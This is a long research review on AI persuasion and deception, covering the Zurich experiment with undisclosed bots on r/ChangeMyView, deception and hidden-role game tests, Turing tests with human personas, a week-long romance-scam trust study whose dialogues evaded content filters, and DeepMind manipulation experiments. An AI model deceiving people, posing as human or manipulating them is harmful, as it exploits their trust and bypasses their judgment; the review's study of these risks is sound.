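The researchers submitted the plan to an ethics committee at the University of Zurich in April 2024, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. It was one of four proposed studies and the only one with AI bots. The committee called it "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules, but this advice was not binding. The forum's rules prohibit undisclosed AI comments, and the researchers told neither the users nor the moderators. They later replaced the values-based arguments they had described to the committee with personalised and fine-tuned ones, without consulting it again.

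The instructions for the profiling model also falsely stated that the users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data, and that the model therefore did not need to worry about ethics or privacy.

The researchers wrote to the moderators in March 2025, after they had finished the experiment. They apologised for breaking the rules, but argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the topic was too important not to study. The moderators filed a complaint with the university. On 26 April, the CMV Mod Team (2025) posted *META* to the forum, telling users what had happened and listing the accounts. The moderators objected to the "psychological manipulation" of people who had not consented, and pointed out that OpenAI had tested the persuasiveness of its models on a downloaded copy of the forum, without involving any users. OpenAI's method is much easier to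 defend, but it lacks the verdict of the person whose view is at stake, which made the Zurich data attractive.

Two days later, Lee called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level." Reddit banned the remaining accounts and announced formal legal demands against the university and the researchers.

The university's committee had already issued the principal investigator a formal warning, but it told the moderators that the project had produced important insights, that the risks were minimal, and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. After the moderators' post, the university announced that the researchers had decided on their own not to publish. It also told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment started, and that nobody at the university worked on it while it ran. However, the draft cites the committee's approval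 as its ethical clearance, so it remains unclear who was responsible.

The researchers at first insisted that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, but later issued a "full and deeply felt apology". Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, disputed the claim that deceiving people without their consent was low risk. In the same article, Sara Gilbert of Cornell University argued that the experiment had damaged the forum, which only works if people trust that they are talking to other people. A press report archived in the AI Incident Database describes fears that the uproar would make it harder for scholars with more conventional methods to study AI's influence on people.

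Some deception is common in research on misinformation, because people behave differently when they know what a study is testing. Scientists normally hide the exact purpose from volunteers and explain it afterwards, but the Reddit users had not volunteered for a study. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist who sits on Switzerland's national ethics commission, told Horizons in *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that taking part in a study is a service to science, so participants must be told about the risks even when these are low.

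By late May 2025, Reddit was strengthening its checks that users are human, according to Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025). The Zurich data protection commissioner had not opened a formal investigation when Swissinfo asked, because it was unclear whether the university or individual researchers were responsible. The university promised an internal investigation and stricter reviews of such studies. By late 2026, neither the university nor Reddit appears to have announced the outcome of the investigation or the legal demands.

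### What the forum tested that a laboratory can't

The posters were not paid to read and had no experimenter to please. They could ignore a comment or leave at any time, and most comments on the forum got no response from them. The bots' replies also had to compete with dozens of others for their attention. The deltas the bots received are good evidence that an AI's arguments can work under these conditions, even if the true advantage over human users is much smaller than reported.

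But r/ChangeMyView is one of the easiest places outside a laboratory to persuade someone. As in the conspiracy dialogues, people explained their views and reasons before the model wrote anything, but these posters had also asked strangers to argue against those views.

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) argues that the persuasiveness measured in studies has not shown up in the world. He reasons that if every campaign and intelligence agency had access to superhuman persuasion, we should see it working by now. The Reddit experiment can't be used to refute this, because it shows what models do when people ask for a counterargument, and most voters don't ask for one.

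*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, November 2026) tested these situations separately. Some of the 3,160 participants used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation at the end. Eight weeks of quiet argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. The covertly persuasive chatbot may have had few chances to argue, since people don't often ask a chatbot about economic policy.

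The Reddit bots hid that they were bots, but everyone could see that they were trying to change the poster's mind. Kalla's stealth chatbot hid the attempt to persuade, and it hardly persuaded anyone. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot make its users engage in an argument. Users on r/ChangeMyView had already asked for one, so the Reddit bots did not face this obstacle.

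## Deception, impersonation and false trust

The Reddit bots passed as people and invented biographies, and nobody measured how much either helped them. Other researchers have studied such deceit piece by piece. It draws on at least four abilities, and a model might have one without the others:

- Working out what someone else wrongly believes, and what they will do as a result. Nearly all tests of this have used invented characters or other models as the audience.
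- Arguing for a falsehood on request. Experiments on people have already shown that models can do this, since they raised belief in conspiracy theories and steered quiz takers to wrong answers more often than human persuaders did.
- Passing as human. Researchers have tested this on people, in conversations of a few minutes.
- Gaining someone's trust in order to exploit it. Researchers have tested this on people too, but only in small or artificial experiments, because ethics committees do not allow real harm.

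### Misleading a burglar

Until 2023, the evidence that AI systems could deceive was mostly anecdotal. Hagendorff (2023), in *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models*, mentions a robot arm that learned to place its hand between a ball and the camera instead of grasping the ball. He also mentions a language model that pretended to be blind to get an online worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out.

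Hagendorff tested ten language models on short stories. In one, the model is in a house with a burglar, who asks where a valuable object is. That object is in one room and a cheap one is in another. Only the model knows which is which, and its goal is to protect the valuable object. GPT-4 pointed to the wrong room in 98 per cent of versions of this story. In a similar story, it always put a misleading label on the wrong box. Most older models did about as well as guessing.

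A harder version adds a friend, who warns that the burglar expects a trick. The best move is then to point to the right room, because the burglar will go to the other one. GPT-4 did this in only 12 per cent of cases, while guessing between the two rooms would have given 50 per cent. It usually played the trick that the burglar was expecting. In the version with labels, it chose correctly in 62 per cent of cases.

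However, GPT-4 could predict what a suspicious person would do. When Hagendorff described a similar situation with the trick already played and asked where the person would look, it answered correctly at least 95 per cent of the time. It failed only at choosing what to tell that person. Sceptics expect this gap between predicting and choosing in a system that has read about people without practising on them, but it narrowed a great deal when Hagendorff told GPT-4 to think step by step about everyone's intentions, beliefs and knowledge, which raised its scores to 70 and 73 per cent. Developers now train many models to reason before they answer, so GPT-4's failures in July 2023 are weak evidence about current systems.

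One objection is that the stories resemble published puzzles. Hagendorff wrote them himself so that the models couldn't have seen them in training, but he modelled them on psychological tests. The best known, from 1983, tests whether children understand that someone will look for an object where they wrongly believe it is. A model that has read many discussions of such tests could be completing a familiar plot, which would also explain why a twist caused trouble. Hagendorff similarly thinks that large models pick up deceptive strategies from descriptions in their training data.

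*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that the stories leave too little for the model to work out. Each one states what the other character knows and gives the model a goal it can achieve only by deceit. A real deceiver has to work out what the other person believes, and may get it wrong. It is also unclear why newer models did so much better than older ones. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, lists larger models, memorised text and training on human ratings as possible causes, and says that nobody has yet separated their effects.

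### Games with a hidden liar

Hidden-role games are a harder test because the other players are looking for lies. In Mafia, for example, a few players secretly belong to the mafia and try to avoid suspicion while everyone votes on whom to eliminate.

In most of these tests, models play every part. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes a murder game called Hoodwinked, in which GPT-4 got away with its crimes more often than smaller models did. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (2025) also had models play every role, in a reduced version of Mafia.

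*Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) compared Mafia games among models with 28 games among people. Another model read the transcripts and tried to name the two mafia members, and it did worse on the games played by models. The models were better than people at hiding from this reader, but no person in the study played against a lying model, so the result doesn't show that people would have missed them.

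In *RogueAI* (2026), a web game tested on the Italian public for three days, players questioned AI agents to find the one that had permission to deceive them. They succeeded in 56.6 per cent of 415 completed sessions, while a simple statistical program that used only surface features of the replies succeeded 75.6 per cent of the time. The deception therefore worked partly because players looked for the wrong signs and missed the traces that the lies left in the wording. Better-informed players might do much better.

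### Passing as human

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine should count as intelligent if people couldn't tell it from a human in written conversation. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review, points out that this is also a test of deception, because the machine has to make someone believe something false.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the Turing test in its standard form. An interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. The 126 psychology students and 158 online workers who participated took turns as interrogators and as the people being questioned. Everyone being questioned tried to seem human.

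All the language models received a basic prompt telling them to convince the interrogator that they were human. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B also ran with a longer prompt, which gave them the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, as a check on the interrogators. The table shows how often interrogators chose the machine as the human.

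| Machine | Students (%) | Online workers (%) | All (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, basic prompt | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17 | 25 | 21 |

Interrogators who couldn't tell the machine from the person would pick the machine as the human half the time. The interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with the persona much more often than that, so it seemed more human to them than the people did. With the basic prompt, the same model fooled them in only about a third of the games, and GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA.

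The persona that doubled GPT-4.5's score had come from trials on people. Jones and Bergen had tried five prompts and seven models on visitors to a public website, and kept the prompt and the two models that did best. The choice of prompt made the difference between failing the test and passing it. Whether the credit belongs to the model or to the people who wrote the prompt matters for the question of what a model learns from text, because neither model did as well when told only to seem human. Jones and Bergen argue that the distinction doesn't matter, since a developer could train a model to behave like this permanently, and that is true for anyone worried about being fooled.

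The persona mostly restrained the models by making their replies short and their knowledge modest. This restraint is an odd but real social skill. Interrogators who picked someone as the human because of that participant's lack of knowledge were among the most likely to be right.

The interrogators relied mainly on small talk, asking about daily life or personal details in 61 per cent of games. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. The most effective tactics were saying something strange and trying to make the model ignore its instructions, but few people used them.

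Jones and Bergen say that superficial tricks can't fully explain the result, because the machine had to seem more human than a particular real person each time. But the setting favored the machine, because the real people were talking to strangers for only five minutes and had no reward for being convincing. Students were better than online workers at spotting the machines, perhaps because they could ask one another about campus slang and places to eat. Online workers picked Llama with its persona as the human more often than they picked the real person, but students did not.

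### A week of texting

Other researchers have shown that language models can write phishing emails, which have to convince the reader only once. But in a romance scam, the scammer spends weeks or months becoming the victim's friend or partner before suggesting a fake investment.

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, imitated the trust-building stage in a controlled study. They told volunteers, most of them from a university community, that they would text two people for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day each. One was a person, and the other was a software agent that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the conversation. All chats stayed platonic, and both partners followed a similar plan. On the last day, each partner tried to get the volunteer to install a harmless app. The researchers then told the volunteers about the AI, a deception that an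 ethics board had approved beforehand. Of the 32 people who started the study, 22 finished it.

The volunteers trusted the AI more than the person (p = 0.007). The difference was clear for emotional trust, but the AI's lead in reliability ratings could be due to chance. The volunteers sent 70 to 80 per cent of their messages to the AI. When the AI asked them to install its app, 46 per cent did, compared with 18 per cent when the person asked.

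Those percentages represent 10 and 4 of the 22 volunteers. Each volunteer dealt with both partners, so the strength of this evidence depends on how many complied with both, which Gressel and colleagues do not report. If all four who obeyed the human also obeyed the AI, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3 times in 100. If none of them did, the figure would be about 18 in 100. The human also recommended a puzzle game and the AI a productivity tool, and some volunteers may have preferred one app to the other.

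The human partners were also a weak comparison. They came from the first author's university and had six hours of training. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers have months of experience and are often desperate to succeed because criminals force them to work. The researchers consider their human partners' results a conservative estimate of what a criminal group can do.

After learning that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly said which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, since people reinterpret small oddities once they know the answer. But Jones and Bergen's interrogators also knew that one of their partners was a machine, and most of them still mistook GPT-4.5 for the human when it used its persona. A week of messages may give people more evidence than five minutes does, even if they don't use it until they have a reason to.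 If so, the AI went undetected for a week largely because the volunteers weren't checking whether their partners were human.

### Manipulation with money at stake

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) report a much larger set of experiments by Google DeepMind in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They define manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting facts. The nine studies covered three topics and had 10,101 participants in total across Britain, the United States and India.

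Participants gave their view on a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky fund, or chose between two food supplements. Then they did one of three things:

- read information cards that favoured one side
- talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side but was told not to deceive them or invent misinformation
- talked to Gemini 3 Pro with the same kind of goal and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt.

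Afterwards, participants gave their view again and could act on it with a small bonus, by donating it to a campaign group, investing it, or giving it up for a trial of the supplement. The researchers had invented the groups, funds and supplements, and told everyone so at the end. The following percentages are calculated from the published counts. "Changed sides" covers only people who started on the other side.

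| Subject | Outcome | Cards (%) | AI with a goal (%) | AI told to manipulate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Changed sides | 31 | 46 | 49 |
| Public policy | Donated | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| Finance | Changed sides | 35 | 62 | 65 |
| Finance | Invested | 52 | 60 | 62 |
| Health | Changed sides | 46 | 41 | 55 |
| Health | Paid for a trial | 10 | 10 | 11 |

The AI was most effective in finance, where it also clearly affected what people did with their money. The differences in donations and supplement trials could be due to chance. On health, the AI given only a goal did no better than the cards. Participants found it repetitive and not very knowledgeable on this topic, which Akbulut and colleagues think may be a side effect of its safety training.

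Manipulative tactics added little to the AI's persuasiveness. In the policy conversations, it used them in 30 per cent of its replies when told to and in 9 per cent when not. Yet the two versions changed about as many minds, and the manipulative one persuaded clearly more people to change sides only on health. Conversations in which the AI appealed to fear or guilt were less successful than others, while those in which it blamed or disparaged a group were more successful. These are correlations, and another model identified the tactics. That model agreed closely with experts on clear cases but with human raters on only 57 per cent of a harder set.

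The cards are a weak baseline for measuring social skill. People spent at least five turns talking to the AI, which could answer their questions, while the cards contained six short arguments. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the conversation may simply have helped people engage with the technical details of the funds.

They also had the model talk to other models playing participants. In these simulated conversations, manipulative tactics appeared in 65 per cent of the replies when the instructions demanded them, about twice as often as with people. Part of the difference may come from harsher instructions, which the researchers could use because no person would see the replies, but they think simulated participants also behave differently from real ones. This is a reason to be careful with tests such as *CogManip* (2026), which compares 13 models on manipulation but has GPT-4o play the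 human user and judge the results.

### Acting against one's own interest

These studies are relevant to Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. A fair test would compare AI with trained human persuaders at getting people to do something that harms them. Four experiments come close to such a test.

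| Experiment | What people did | What it cost them | Human persuaders | AI's result against the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz with prizes | Accepted a wrong answer | A lower chance of £10 | Online workers | 46% against 35% |
| Charity appeal | Gave away part of a £1 bonus | Up to £1 | Professional canvassers | 21p against 7p |
| Week of texting | Installed an app | Almost nothing | University recruits with six hours' training | 46% against 18% |
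| Choice of funds | Invested a bonus | Up to half the bonus | None, only cards | 60–62% against 52% |

None of these studies had both trained human persuaders and people who clearly acted against their own interests. The quiz takers harmed their own chances, but the humans persuading them had no training. The canvassers were professionals, but giving 20p to Save the Children isn't obviously against the donor's interest. Investing in a fund isn't clearly a mistake either, since the researchers randomly chose whether the AI recommended the safe fund or the risky one.

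The forecast is also ambiguous. If it covers deceiving people about what is good for them, the quiz is evidence against it, because the quiz takers who accepted wrong answers believed they were right, just as victims of investment fraud expect to make money. If Narayanan and Kapoor mean only getting people to do something they know is bad for them, none of the four is relevant.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* was therefore too quick to treat Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion as refuted or about to be. But the evidence doesn't favour the prediction. The AI did better in all four experiments, including the one against professionals, and their best defence is that researchers haven't recruited the right professionals. The people best at getting others to harm themselves are fraudsters, and no ethics committee would let researchers test them on real victims.

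Scammers' own use of AI provides some indirect evidence. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in or around scam compounds in Southeast Asia, many of them trafficking survivors. The interviews covered AI from late 2024, and all 34 people interviewed from then on said scammers used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. Nobody described a scam that ran without people, and the insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than the models. They also said the most skilled staff handled the last stage, when the victim hands over large sums, because it requires improvisation and a careful reading of emotions. So in 2025 people still did the part of the job that best fits Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast, though this may reflect the scammers' caution more than the models' limits.

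### Skill or patience

To deceive someone over time, a person normally has to remember what the other believes, notice doubts, and decide when to push. The AI in the texting study did only some of this itself. The researchers' software kept summaries of earlier days for it, and the week's plan came from real scammers' playbooks and chats with victims. The model therefore received, as text, a strategy that criminals had developed through long practice on people.

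Even with this help, the AI made mistakes that should have ruined the deception. It forgot one volunteer's name and introduced itself a second time, but recovered with a simple excuse. Volunteers seem to have forgiven it because it was pleasant company. One called it "a very good listener, interested in everything I had to say". A chatbot's ordinary post-training already encourages friendly, attentive replies, and the AI never got tired or bored.

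That friendliness also makes the deceit hard to detect. Gressel and colleagues generated 250 week-long romance-scam dialogues and ran three companies' content filters on them. The filters flagged some dialogues, but only for innocent remarks. No single message was objectionable. A model can carry out this stage of a scam without special training in deceit if it is told to be friendly and to hide that it is an AI.

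But the human partners had the same kind of plan and did worse with it. Listening well to a stranger for a week and picking up on what they have said is a large part of what people mean by social skill, whatever the listener's motives. It is hard to say how much of the AI's advantage came from better replies and how much from more of them. In the contest with champion debaters, the AI's lead disappeared when it was limited to human speed and length. Repeating the texting study with a similar limit and with skilled, well-paid human partners would show whether the AI was better at winning trust or only more available.

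## How predicting text could teach a model to persuade

Most of the models in these experiments had no known training in persuasion, so their ability must have come largely from pretraining and from general training in conversation. It isn't obvious why predicting what people write should teach a model to change their minds.

### What a good prediction requires

Someone on a forum might argue against raising the retirement age because builders' bodies wear out by 60, and a commenter might suggest letting builders draw their pensions earlier than office workers. A model can predict the poster's reply better if it has picked up why the poster holds this view. A poster who worries about builders may well concede, while one who mentioned builders but mostly wants to retire early will probably find another objection.

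Pretraining rewards this kind of understanding. The model gives a probability to each possible next piece of text, and its penalty is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the text that came next. Suppose, for example, that posters concede after 35 per cent of the replies that address their real reason and after 5 per cent of those that miss it, and that the two kinds of reply are equally common. A model that can't tell them apart does best by giving a concession a probability of 20 per cent, for an average penalty of 0.72 bits. A model that can tell them apart can reduce the average to 0.61 bits. To save those 0.11 bits, the model has to work out what the poster cares about and whether the reply addresses it, which a persuader also needs to know.

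Learning about motives saves only a tiny part of the several hundred bits it probably takes to predict the exact words of a long reply. A model will probably learn grammar, vocabulary and common facts first, because they save much more, and learn about motives only if it is large and trained on a lot of text.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that a model needs to infer what kind of person wrote a text to predict it well, because people's writing depends on their beliefs and goals, and the training data contain only the writing. He tested this on an invented encyclopedia. Some of its authors believed one set of statements, some believed a different set, and the rest believed both, even where the two sets contradicted each other. He trained a small model on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, without labelling the authors. A simple classifier could identify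 the type of author 98 per cent of the time from the model's internal state partway through an article. When Andreas set the model's starting state to the average for one type, it wrote in keeping with that type's beliefs 89 per cent of the time.

He also describes a 2017 experiment that used real text. Radford and colleagues trained a model on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. A single number inside the model tracked whether a review was favourable, and it predicted the ratings with 92 per cent accuracy. Forcing this number up or down made the model write praise or complaints.

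Liking a pair of trousers is much simpler than having reasons to oppose a pension reform, and Andreas accepts that such experiments show only a small part of what people believe and want. The experiments are also about the writer of a text, whereas a persuader has to understand the reader. This difference matters less in a conversation, because the person who reads one message writes the next.

### Tests of reasoning about other minds

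Psychologists call the ability to work out what others believe and want "theory of mind". The usual test is a false-belief story like those Hagendorff adapted. In one such story, Maxi puts his chocolate in a blue cupboard, someone moves it to a green one while he is out, and the child being tested has to say where Maxi will look for it.

Language models began to pass such tests a few years ago. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026), the psychologist Michal Kosinski found that GPT-3.5 answered 93 per cent of his false-belief questions correctly, about as many as a nine-year-old. For his 2024 article, a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new stories that models could not have memorised. *Understanding Large Language Models* reports that GPT-4 solved about as many of these as six-year-olds do. The newer model got the younger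 age, which suggests that these ages depend heavily on the choice of stories and how strictly the researchers mark the answers.

Also in 2024, James Strachan and colleagues gave GPT-4 a wide range of these tests. It matched adults on false beliefs and beat them at understanding irony and other nonliteral remarks. Models in other studies beat children of seven to ten on simple stories but did worse when they had to say what one character thinks another believes. Persuaders need this skill whenever a listener, like the burglar who expected a trick, suspects them of something.

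Small changes to the stories can make a model fail. In one classic test, someone finds an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the right answer is that they will expect chocolate. In 2023, the cognitive scientist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so the popcorn was visible. GPT-3.5 still answered that the person would expect chocolate. It seems to have completed the familiar story without accounting for what the person could see. A persuader with this fault would rebut the argument people usually make instead of the one the listener has just made.

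De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) found in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, cope better than older models with changes to the wording of theory of mind puzzles and to the puzzles themselves. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. De Haan and colleagues don't think the models have acquired a new way of reasoning about minds, only that they find the right answer more reliably. The result still matters for the dispute about practice, because the models got better at these puzzles through training that involved no people to reason about.

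*Agentic Large Language Models*, a book-length text from October 2026, concludes that the most advanced models match people on many of these tests, but that simple changes can still cause them to make mistakes.

It also describes a 2024 experiment on the internal activity of two fairly small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, as they read false-belief stories. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read from this activity both what the character believed and what the reader knew to be true. The probes could read the two separately, so the models had kept Maxi's belief apart from the chocolate's real location. Pushing the internal activity in the directions the probes had found changed the models' answers, even on other kinds of task. This is stronger evidence than a test score because it suggests that the models use what they store about a character's beliefs.

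Like Hagendorff's stories, though, these tests state what each character knows, so they don't measure whether a model can find out a listener's reasons by asking.

### Outcomes in the written record

Reed's comparison with learning chess from commentary doesn't hold for written arguments, because a forum thread contains the full exchange, not just commentary on it. On r/ChangeMyView, the thread also shows whether an argument changed the poster's view, since posters who award a delta have to explain why and how it changed.

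Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016), in *Winning Arguments*, tested how much can be learned from this record. They collected over 20,000 discussions from January 2013 to August 2015 and paired similar replies to the same post, only one of which had won a delta. They then tested simple programs on predicting the winner in discussions the programs had not seen. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Predictions based only on which words a reply contained were right 59.6 per cent of the time, and those based on comparing the reply's wording with the original post's were right 65.1 per cent of the time.

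The strongest sign of a winning reply was that it used different words from the post, perhaps because it brought in something the poster hadn't considered. Winning replies were also more likely to link to evidence and less likely to use very intense language. In busy threads, the first two people to reply were three times as likely to win a delta as the tenth, and nobody who replied six or more times in an exchange with the poster won one.

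So the record contains lessons about persuasion, though the program learned only modest ones. It did much worse at predicting which posters would refuse to change their minds at all, scoring 0.54, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People did no better than chance on a version of this task. A large model can get much more out of a text than a 2016 program that counts features of style, but Chen and colleagues found that recent models agree only slightly with real posters, which suggests that much remains hard to predict.

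Other kinds of writing record outcomes less clearly. An email exchange about the price of a used car ends in a sale or an unanswered message. Diplomats write memoirs about what persuaded the other side, and sales manuals describe opening lines that win customers. But writers choose which stories to tell, and customers who hang up rarely write about it, so a reader of sales manuals sees many more successes than a salesperson does. The written record of face-to-face skills is also mostly commentary, so Reed's comparison is much stronger for those skills.

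### How an imitator can do better than its sources

A model that has learned from replies on r/ChangeMyView can persuade better than the average person who wrote them. If it only reproduced typical replies, it would persuade poorly, since nearly all replies there fail to persuade.

One way is to have it imitate the better writers. Andreas describes a test with questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, models answered truthfully about 38 per cent of the time. A prompt that attributed the answers to a "Professor Smith" who thinks carefully before answering raised this to 58 per cent, and one full of conspiracy theories lowered it to less than 20 per cent. None of these prompts contained information about the questions, so the models must already have learned many of the right answers and what sort of writer would give them. The prompts in the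 persuasion experiments probably worked similarly, whether they asked for facts and evidence or gave the model the persona of an introverted young person.

Imitation can also remove individual mistakes. If 60 out of 100 experienced canvassers would choose the better of two replies, a model that always gives the most common answer will choose it every time. But if 60 would choose the worse one, the model will always be wrong. The model also combines what different people know. Few historians of the Kennedy assassination can explain what jet fuel does to steel, but a model has been trained on text about both.

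A model can also write many drafts and send only the best. Suppose that the persuasiveness of its drafts follows the same bell curve as that of its sources' writing. The best of 16 drafts, the number in the Reddit experiment, will then be on average about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, which is better than about 96 per cent of what the sources write. But a judge has to pick that draft, and if its scores have a correlation of only 0.2 with real persuasiveness, the chosen draft will on average be 0.2 × 1.77 = 0.35 standard deviations above the mean, which is better than only about 64 per cent of the sources' writing.

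Finally, a model writes faster than any person, and this speed accounted for all of its lead over the coached debaters. A model can have all these advantages without practising on anyone, though its judge must be able to identify what persuades people.

### Watching and trying

Suppose a forum has open-minded posters, who award a delta to 20 per cent of replies, and stubborn ones, who award one to 2 per cent. The style of a reply doesn't affect whether either group awards a delta. But people tend to write gently to posters who seem open-minded and bluntly to those who seem stubborn, so 80 per cent of gentle replies but only 20 per cent of blunt ones go to open-minded posters.

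| Style of reply | Share sent to open-minded posters | Replies that win a delta |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 80% | 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 2% = 16.4% |
| Blunt | 20% | 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 2% = 5.6% |
| Either, chosen by coin toss | 50% | 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 2% = 11% |

In this forum, gentle replies succeed almost three times as often as blunt ones. Learning this pattern will help a model predict deltas, but writing gently won't make its replies more persuasive. If half of the posters are open-minded and a persuader picks a style at random for each poster, both styles succeed 11 per cent of the time, as the last row shows.

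The record can even make the better approach look worse. If blunt replies worked better, adding 3 percentage points with both kinds of poster, they would still succeed only 8.6 per cent of the time in the record, compared with 16.4 per cent for gentle ones, because they went to stubborn posters more often. More text of the same kind wouldn't correct this. A model would have to recognise stubborn posters from what they write, which Tan and colleagues found very hard. They also don't claim that any feature of the winning replies caused the success.

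Some text avoids this problem. Tan and colleagues compared two replies to the same post, so the poster's stubbornness couldn't explain why only one of them persuaded the poster. A model that reads whole threads can make the same comparison, but if the gentler reply succeeds, the model can't rule out that its writer also knew more about the subject. Models also read the published results of randomised experiments on persuasion, but these usually concern broad tactics and don't show which of two replies to send to a particular person.

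Practice on people doesn't automatically solve the problem either. A canvasser who is gentle with friendly-looking people will draw the same false lesson from those conversations as someone who reads about them. To learn what works, a persuader has to vary its approach independently of who is listening, which is much easier for a program than for a person.

### Small errors over long conversations

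Another argument for practice comes from research on robots and game-playing programs that learn by copying an expert. An expert driver stays in the middle of the road, so a program that copies the driver gets no examples of how to get back from the verge. When the program makes a small mistake, it ends up in a situation it wasn't trained on, where it is more likely to make another.

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) worked out how bad this can get. Suppose the copy has a chance *e* of making a mistake at each step in the situations the expert meets, and each step has a loss between 0 and 1. Over *T* steps, the copy's total loss can exceed the expert's by up to *eT*². If the expert can correct the copy during training, and one mistake adds no more than about 1 to the total loss, the gap is only about *eT*. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) describe such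 a method in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The copy acts, the expert marks what they would have done in each situation it got into, and the copy trains on these examples as well.

The following table shows the extra loss, in turns of conversation, when *e* = 0.02. The third column assumes that the first mistake ruins the turn it occurs in and every later one, so the expected loss is the sum of 1 − 0.98ᵗ over all turns *t*.

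| Length of conversation | Each mistake costs one turn (*eT*) | First mistake ruins the rest | Upper limit (*eT*²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 turns | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| 100 turns | 2 | 57 | 200 |

A conversation of 100 turns can't have more than 100 ruined turns, so a limit of 200 gives no information. The limit stops being useful once *T* exceeds 1/*e*, which here is 50 turns. The third column is more informative because it shows that a 2 per cent error rate could ruin more than half of a long conversation.

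A typical conversation in the contests against debaters had six turns, so even in the worst case the AI would have lost less than one of them. Its success there is therefore weak evidence of whether it could handle a long relationship. But the worst case may be unrealistic for conversations. The AI in the texting experiment recovered even after forgetting a volunteer's name. People often misunderstand and apologise to each other in writing, so the written record contains many examples of how to recover.

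Later theory is also more favorable to imitation. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied copying with the logarithmic penalty that language models also use in pretraining. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and the copy could reproduce the expert exactly, the gap between the copy's performance and the expert's grows only in proportion to *T*. Without further assumptions, having the expert correct the copy can't improve on this. Human persuaders don't always do the same thing in the same situation, and for such experts the gap can still grow with *T*² unless mistakes are easy to recover from. In simplified language-generation experiments, Foster and colleagues found that length made little difference, but they describe these results as more nuanced than those for games and simulated robots.

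All of these results compare the copy with the expert it learned from, so at best they show that the copy will do about as well.

### The case for experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the leading reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton accept that copying people is enough to reach a competent level at many tasks, but think it probably can't produce superhuman ability in many important ones. AlphaProof, a program that earned a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, started from about 100,000 proofs by people and then generated 100 million more by trial and error. AlphaZero found new strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play.

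Silver and Sutton's argument about feedback applies to persuasion. When people rate a model's answers, they judge them before seeing any consequences, so the model can't discover a good approach that the raters don't appreciate. They want systems to learn from results instead, such as exam scores for a tutor or sales for a business. People can also report results, as when someone who has eaten a cake says whether it was tasty, which is better feedback than an expert's judgment of the recipe alone. A chatbot could likewise learn more about persuasion from people whose opinions changed than from raters who picked the more convincing reply.

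This fits the finding that models didn't adopt the most persuasive approach until experiments on people had shown which one it was. But learning by imitation may limit models less in persuasion than in mathematics. AlphaProof can use a proof checker to find out immediately and exactly whether a proof is correct, while human persuaders get such noisy feedback that even the best of them may not be much better than a good imitator can become.

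Trial and error would also take a lot of listeners' time, unless a company learned from its users' ordinary conversations. At 14 minutes each, 100 million conversations would take about 23 million hours.

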